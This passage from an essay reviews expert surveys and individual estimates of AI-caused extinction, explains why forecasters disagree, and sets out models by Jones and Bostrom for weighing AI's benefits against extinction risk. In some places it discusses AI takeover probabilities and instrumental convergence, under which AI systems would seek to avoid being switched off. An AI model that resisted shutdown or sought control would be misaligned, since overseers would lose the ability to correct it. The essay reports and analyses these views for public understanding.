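The answers were also inconsistent. One version of the question covered every way future AI advances could cause such an outcome, and another covered only people's inability to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but the group asked about it gave higher estimates. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broad question. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% was 51% for the narrow question and 47% for the broad one, a small gap that may be partly due to chance.

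Many researchers thought that AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly. Asked separately, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The median researcher gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one.

In an earlier study, in 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

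### Objections to the 2023 survey

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and refused to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, researchers had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at everything, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risks carefully.

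His objection about the assumption applies to the question about good and bad outcomes, but not to the three extinction questions, which were about future AI in general. The researchers gave similar answers to both kinds of question, so the assumption probably didn't make much difference. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, since the researchers didn't have to explain how they reached their numbers.

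Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, objected that Grace and colleagues had left out conferences on AI ethics. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited replied, and Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to do so. However, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates and that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

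### What other groups have answered

Few AI researchers brought up existential risk when a survey question didn't mention it. University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for effects on jobs. Another 4% were about keeping AI under control, and 3.9% were about power in the hands of a few companies or people.

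Karanam's results show which dangers AI researchers think of first, not how likely they consider each one. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The results therefore don't contradict the 2023 survey, although Karanam concludes from them that AI researchers aren't very concerned about extinction.

People who work on reducing extinction risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

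Few people would join this field if they thought the danger was negligible, so the 25% doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general. The attendees also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people like us were no longer around.

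*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% said faster progress would. The surveys used different questions and samples, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that opinion has shifted. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely someone thinks a disaster is, since a person might want to stop over a 2% risk or carry on despite a 20% one.

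Researchers also asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 extinction question, and the models gave an answer of about 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). This is not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes much discussion of earlier estimates.

### Estimates from individuals

Estimates by well-known researchers reached a huge audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this with estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Amodei has given a 25% chance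 that things go "really, really badly". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Amodei's and Hubinger's numbers are similar, but Amodei's covers any very bad outcome, while Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. Hubinger's estimate is therefore much more pessimistic than the expert panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives only a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

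Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two estimates gives roughly a 9% chance that both happen.

Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but didn't give a probability (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He expects people to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without more reliable safety methods, and thinks most people could die as a result.

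Estimates from a few famous people don't show what the field as a whole believes. The University College London survey team complained that the range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", Tech Brew (2025) reported. The individual estimates do show that the fear isn't confined to outsiders, since several of the people who gave them help build the systems they are warning about.

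### The forecasts side by side

The figures below are medians, except for the two that describe how many people gave a certain answer.

| Outcome | Who answered, and when | Forecast without a condition | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, May–June 2026 | None | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow |
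| AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Same panel | 62% | None |
| At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040 | Same panel | About the same number as now expected | About 25% if progress is rapid |
| Economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, June–July 2026 | None | 5% if progress is rapid |
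| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI progress becomes three times as fast before 2029 | METR's 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, 2025 | 20% and 8% | 20.5% and 18% if AI beats people at month-long research projects |
| Technology advances over ten times as fast within five years | Grace and colleagues, AI researchers, October 2023 | None | 41–60% that this argument is broadly correct, if AI does nearly all research |
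| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Grace and colleagues, AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% or 10%; 41–51% of researchers gave at least 10% | None |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 people at an AI safety summit, February 2026 | 25% | None |
| Extinction alone by 2100 | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 3% and 0.38% | None |
| Existential risk is the greatest worry about AI | Karanam, AI researchers, published in 2025 | 3.4% of answers | None |

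### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys included a question about how likely humanity is to go extinct if a software intelligence explosion happens. METR came closest when it asked forecasters to assume a tenfold acceleration, but it asked them about changes in energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID. The surveys that did include questions about extinction mostly combined it with disempowerment and didn't specify how fast AI would improve.

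There was also no question about whether AI would cure most cancers within ten years, and the panel's rapid scenario assumes some new cures. The closest evidence on a century of progress in a decade comes from the growth forecast for 2050 and OpenAI's survey of 250 scientists. At most about a fifth of those scientists expected AI to make a discovery in their own field ten times as fast.

The surveys also didn't cover a coup that used AI, a regime that nobody could remove, or a war to stop a rival's AI project. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, asked 350 foreign policy experts how countries would govern AI by 2035. More than 80% expected fragmented rules, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. These answers suggest weak safeguards against a coup or a war, but they don't give a probability of either. Delaney's personal estimates are still the most specific numbers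 available for a preventive attack by China.

The experts' average forecasts on Silver's scale imply about a 30% chance that little will change, with AI's impact by 2040 no greater than that of credit cards.

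## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

These forecasts differ partly because the questions differ. But people who answer the same question also disagree. In 2022, the median AI expert's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate.

One side may have seen evidence that the other has not, or may not know the other's arguments. The two sides may expect AI to improve at different speeds, or disagree about what very capable AI would do to the world. One side may also be better at forecasting. Researchers have gathered evidence on all of these explanations, and disagreement about what very capable AI would do has the most support.

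### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make the other dangers of AI worse.

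Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, including at least 11 of the 20 who ranked the risk among the gravest. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

Many of the doubts were about original ideas. Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find the former harder. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will turn out to matter. A company researcher thought the key step was for AI to judge its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit research. A later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

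Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to their first-hand experience. One said that people inside the companies remember the objections of two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false". Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies.

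Professional culture may widen the disagreement. According to Field and colleagues, company leaders encourage their staff to discuss AI that improves itself. One doctoral student said that a person who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Another professor, from China, said that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away and that Chinese companies care more about making money from applications.

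The views of people who have left the companies could help test these explanations. If first-hand experience persuaded them, most should still see a clear path. If company culture or a financial stake did, their views should have moved towards those of academics. The four former employees had mixed views, but four people are too few to settle the question.

In 2026, after the interviews, AI produced mathematical proofs that went well beyond routine work, which gives the company researchers some support. But those problems were already stated precisely, and a computer could check the answers. A computer can't check the choice of which problem to work on in the same way, so the doctoral student's objection still has some merit.

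Field also reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of that research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Hype alone does not easily explain this, since a company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to ask for a way to slow itself down.

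The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold each one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than those who declined. The team found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as self-improving AI, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The team also looked for dissenters, but the sample was not random, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field.

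Severin Field, the first author, also worked alone when sorting the researchers' statements into themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. To compare groups, the team had Claude classify each person's position from the transcript. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose researchers the team was comparing with academics.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

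If sceptics simply hadn't come across the case for worrying about AI, explaining it to them should narrow the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined this in a survey of 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

He found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and tend to think the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

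Many of the experts did not know basic terms from AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

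Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. In his data, however, unfamiliarity appears to explain only a small part of the disagreement. The strongest correlation he reports between knowing a term and holding one of these beliefs has a magnitude of 0.30, so knowing the term accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

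He also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. One short text is a weak test of whether arguments can persuade people, and only 87 experts continued to the questions after the reading. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

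Most of the experts (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some must have agreed with both, which suggests that they disagree with more worried colleagues partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) similarly reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. A survey only about risks this century would count these people as unconcerned.

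### How fast AI improves, or what it does

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its economic effects. Its survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast how the US economy would do in slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and how likely each scenario was. The scenarios were much like those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

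Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% without assuming anything about AI. The median forecast for the rapid scenario was 4% among superforecasters and 5.3% among the AI specialists. Growth of 3.5% doubles the economy in 20 years instead of 28, which is a large change but far short of a century of progress in a decade. The economists' most common explanation was that businesses take decades to make full use of a new technology. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

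The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues later measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of forecasts, and reached the opposite conclusion.

Two pairs of imaginary forecasters show how this works. Ann and Bob's numbers come from an example in the paper. Cara and Dan's are invented, but closer to the economists' answers.

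| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 8% | 6% | 4.5% | 3% |
| Growth otherwise | 2% | 2.4% | 3% | 2% |
| Overall growth forecast | 4.4% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

Ann's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.4%, about 1.6 percentage points higher than Bob's. To see how much of this gap comes from their beliefs about AI, we can keep each person's probabilities but give both the same growth rates. Averaged across the two of them, these rates are 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise. (Ann's 8% counts for more in the first average because she thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Bob does.) Their overall forecasts would still be about 1.6 points apart, so they disagree mainly about AI.

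Cara and Dan start 1.2 points apart. If they also use the same growth rates (4% and 2.47% in their case), the gap shrinks to about 0.15 points, so they disagree mainly about the economy.

Karger and colleagues do the same calculation with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a pair, the variance due to beliefs about AI is the square of half the gap that remains when both people use the same growth rates. For Ann and Bob, this is 0.8², or about 0.65.

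The variance due to beliefs about the economy depends on how far apart Ann and Bob are within each scenario. If progress is rapid, Ann has 80% of the weight and Bob 20%, and they are two points apart, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64. If progress is not rapid, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4², or about 0.04. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%, so the combined variance is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04, or about 0.19. Beliefs about AI contribute more than three times as much. For Cara and Dan, beliefs about AI contribute 0.006 and beliefs about the economy contribute 0.29, almost 50 times as much.

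The real economists were much more like Cara and Dan. In their forecasts of growth up to 2030, disagreement about the effects of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress for only 0.3%. The remaining variance, about 84%, came from each economist's own uncertainty, since they gave a range of possible growth rates as well as a best guess. Disagreement about effects was also larger than disagreement about pace in forecasts of employment, household income and wealth inequality, and in every other group surveyed.

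A second survey supports this result. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel some of the same questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the Chicago study, but forecast the same overall growth of 2.5%. The two samples differed, so this is only a rough check.

However, the 0.3% is small partly because the economists expect even rapid progress to make little difference to growth. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point disagreement changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. For people who think it would raise growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same disagreement would change the forecast by about 3.6 points. The Chicago result therefore applies to people who expect modest effects, and disagreement about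 the pace of AI could matter much more among those who expect an explosion to transform the economy.

Two people who both assume rapid progress may also imagine different kinds of AI, such as one with excellent robots and one without. Karger and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could be about AI. They think the effect was limited because participants who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it described.

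Forecasters may also struggle to take the rapid scenario seriously, even when they are instructed to assume it in a survey. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that in two years of work on the economics of AI he never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that this might happen and that things would then "go bananas". One economist's change of mind is weak evidence about the others, but the Chicago survey also displayed past growth rates prominently next to its questions, and Karger and colleagues say this may have kept the forecasts too close to those rates.

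### Should people trust the better forecasters?

When experts disagree, it makes sense to trust those who have been right before. This can be tried with the 2022 extinction estimates, because the tournament that produced them also asked about the near future. From June to October that year, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known.

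The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. The institute looked at four tests of AI, including whether it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

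This is a weaker reason to trust the more worried group than it seems, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, such as how cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be by 2024. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether participants with more accurate short-term forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so relying on the best short-term forecasters does not favour either high or low estimates of extinction risk.

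Accuracy on AI questions may still be more relevant than accuracy on the price of hydrogen. Superforecasters who expected AI to improve slowly would give extinction a low probability, and AI has improved faster than they expected. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because in METR's pilot study, superforecasters gave far lower estimates than experts for extreme events even when both groups assumed that AI progress became ten times as fast.

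The next tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute in time

In July 2025, CSET brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to discuss how far AI could automate its own development. They often talked past one another because they imagined the process differently. The workshop report describes four possibilities: an explosion, a fizzle, a bottleneck at tasks that AI cannot do, and research that keeps needing people for new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

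All four begin with AI doing a growing share of the work, so the rapid rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research is compatible with all of them.

Each side can also explain away results that seem to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick improvement. Similarly, rapid automation of research tasks may speed up the automation of everything else, or it may only show that the tasks easiest to specify and check are automated first.

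Evidence that is likely whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming should change opinions only slightly, even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a sceptic gives an explosion a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 95% chance that AI would write most of a company's code before an explosion, and an 80% chance that it would do so even if progress were going to level off. When AI does write most of the code, she should raise her 20% to only about 23%. A result with a 90% chance before an explosion and a 10% chance otherwise would raise her 20% to 69%, but the two sides would first have to agree on such a result.

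*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about how large the gap is between an AI system's test scores and its ability to do real work. Both sides accept that a high score doesn't mean the system can do the corresponding job, as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* explains. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and a perfect score on a programming test would not surprise them. *AI 2027* treats some of the same tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

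The most informative evidence may also come last. CSET ranks research tasks by difficulty, from writing code, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to directing a whole research programme. It knew of no tests for the two hardest levels, and warns that there may be little sign of progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before AI can do all of the research. How quickly AI moves from one level to the next could give an earlier indication.

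Even if AI companies fully automated their research, the effects on the rest of society would still be uncertain. Some people at the workshop found it obvious that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at almost everything else. Others thought companies would have to collect a lot of new data for each field. Large effects could follow quickly if AI could learn a new job from a few examples, but society would have longer to respond if it needed many examples or years of trial and error in the real world.

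AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) offers more hope that evidence can help resolve the disagreement. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, and the commentary traces the gap to three assumptions that people can start testing now. Those tests may help if AI changes the economy over many years. But in an intelligence explosion, most of the change could happen inside a few companies within a year, before it appeared in any economic statistics.

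## How should a chance of great benefit be weighed against a chance of extinction?

People who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two people both think that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of ending most disease. One compares this to Russian roulette and wants to stop, while the other has a parent with cancer and wants to hurry. They disagree about what the benefits are worth, and they may also disagree about whether waiting would reduce the risk of extinction.

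### How much risk is extra income worth?

The economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024). In the simplest case, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a number Jones made up for illustration. The question is how many years people should keep using the AI.

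To compare money with survival, he values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so using it is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their spending. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk is as bad as losing 10% of consumption, which cancels the gain, and they should stop using the AI.

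How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

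If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2. From the beginning, the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones also considers a case where the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI, and fast growth then continues forever. If γ is 2, his numbers give this formula:

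value of a year of life = 7 − 1/c

Here c is consumption, which is set to 1 today. A year of life is therefore worth 6 now, and no increase in consumption could raise that above 7.

Later years count for less. Their weight falls by 2% a year, half of it because 1% of people die each year and half because society gives less weight to the future. Adding up all future years gives these totals:

- Without AI, with 2% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
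- With AI, with 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

People should adopt the AI if the second total, multiplied by the chance of survival, is larger than the first. That requires a risk of extinction below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The same calculation works for larger benefits:

| What AI brings | Total value | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
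| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 466.7 | 30.4% |

Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. This would raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth would, because the ceiling of 7 limits the benefit of extra income but not the benefit of extra years of life. By this reasoning, someone should accept a 10% risk of extinction if they expect AI to double lifespans, but not if they expect it mainly to make people richer.

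In this model, curing cancer would not justify a 10% risk of extinction. Americans would live about three years longer if nobody died of cancer, which raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to about 6.3%. The case for accepting large risks depends on AI slowing ageing itself, or at least curing most of the other diseases that kill old people.

The model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model by adding the option of a pause. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

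### Bostrom's case for hurrying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines when to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient could die during the operation but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes.

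The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of the launch killing everyone is x, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

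These limits also assume a choice between now and never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safer AI, the results are less extreme. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch immediately. If it starts at 20%, people should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, a little over nine years. In the last two cases, they would launch with about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

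The risk is that high because waiting is also dangerous in the model. With 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Once the risk from AI has fallen to about 19%, another year of research lowers it by less than two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the deaths during that year.

But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With a death rate closer to the real one, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% would be several years instead of eight months.

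Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once the system is finished, because researchers can then test it directly. He concludes that it would often be best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. An intelligence explosion would make such a pause hard to maintain, because rivals would be advancing fastest during it.

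Bostrom's case for haste would also be weaker if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, could slow ageing. He gives the example of a treatment that would soon cut age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to spend that time making AI safer.

People's interests differ too. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. An 85-year-old probably couldn't wait 20 years for a safer launch, as a healthy 25-year-old could. Jones also finds that poorer people would have more reason to gamble on faster growth.

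### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for this paper, under which that is not an extra loss, because people who never exist have no interests to protect. On an impersonal view, a future full of good lives is valuable whoever lives them, and losing it could be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

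In 2003, Bostrom argued that on an impersonal view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction. According to a note on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he left the impersonal analysis out of that paper for length, and choosing the best timeline overall would require weighing other important considerations. The mathematician Olle Häggström is nonetheless alarmed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

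In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. With no discounting, it falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer. The population would also grow faster, with fewer deaths and the same birth rate.

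The 91% assumes that people would never get those longer lives without taking the gamble. If slower progress would double lifespans a century later anyway, hurrying would help only the generations born before then, while extinction would prevent all later generations from living at all. If AI progress at its current pace would eventually help deliver the same benefits, as Chan and colleagues think, counting future people strongly favours caution.

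### What a two-year delay would cost

Suppose AI would end all cancer deaths as soon as it was powerful enough, and a slowdown postponed that by two years. With close to 10 million cancer deaths a year, the delay would cost about 20 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 83 million lives on average. The delay would break even if it reduced the risk by:

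20 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

That reduction would lower a 10% risk to 9.76%. If AI would prevent deaths from every cause, the two-year delay would result in about 124 million more deaths, and the break-even reduction would be six times as large. Counting future people makes the break-even reduction much smaller. The last column adds 100 billion of them, about as many as would be born in 750 years at today's rate.

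| Deaths during a two-year delay | Break-even reduction, counting people now alive | Break-even reduction, also counting 100 billion future people |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer only: 20 million | 0.24 points | 0.02 points |
| All causes: 124 million | 1.5 points | 0.11 points |

Now suppose the delay would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, which would save an average of 83 million people now alive. That is more than would die of cancer during the delay but fewer than would die from all causes. So two people who accept these numbers could still disagree about the delay if one expects AI to cure only cancer and the other expects it to cure everything. If they also counted the 100 billion future people, both would favour the delay.

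The table probably overstates how many cancer deaths a delay would cause. It assumes that AI would save every patient at once, but clinical trials and uneven access to treatment would hold back cures even without a slowdown. Researchers could also keep using existing AI to study cancer during a slowdown in the most powerful general systems. Most people who die of cancer are older than average, so they usually lose fewer years of life than the average person would lose to extinction, unless AI would also have stopped them ageing.

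The most important assumption is how much a delay would lower the risk, and nobody has measured that. The break-even reductions are tiny compared with the disagreement among forecasters, whose median estimates of the risk range from below 1% to 25%. Surveys are too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 9.76%, so it is more useful to ask what researchers would do with the extra time.

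Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that when people first proposed a pause in 2023, AI was too weak for researchers to learn much about how powerful systems go wrong. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. On his view, a short delay could still be worthwhile, since 0.24 points is a small improvement, but most of the danger would remain.

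A delay could also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that a pause might move AI development to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If companies stopped training new models but kept collecting chips and better algorithms, progress could be explosive when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, and then the cures would never arrive. These dangers depend on how governments design a pause, so they are weaker objections to a slowdown that covers all the leading developers and includes checks on their work.

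### Calls to slow down, and the response

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by more than a thousand AI company employees, asked the US government for tools to control the pace of automated research. It called for an international effort to develop them, because no company or country wants to slow down alone, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can all support this request, since having the tools does not commit anyone to using them. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

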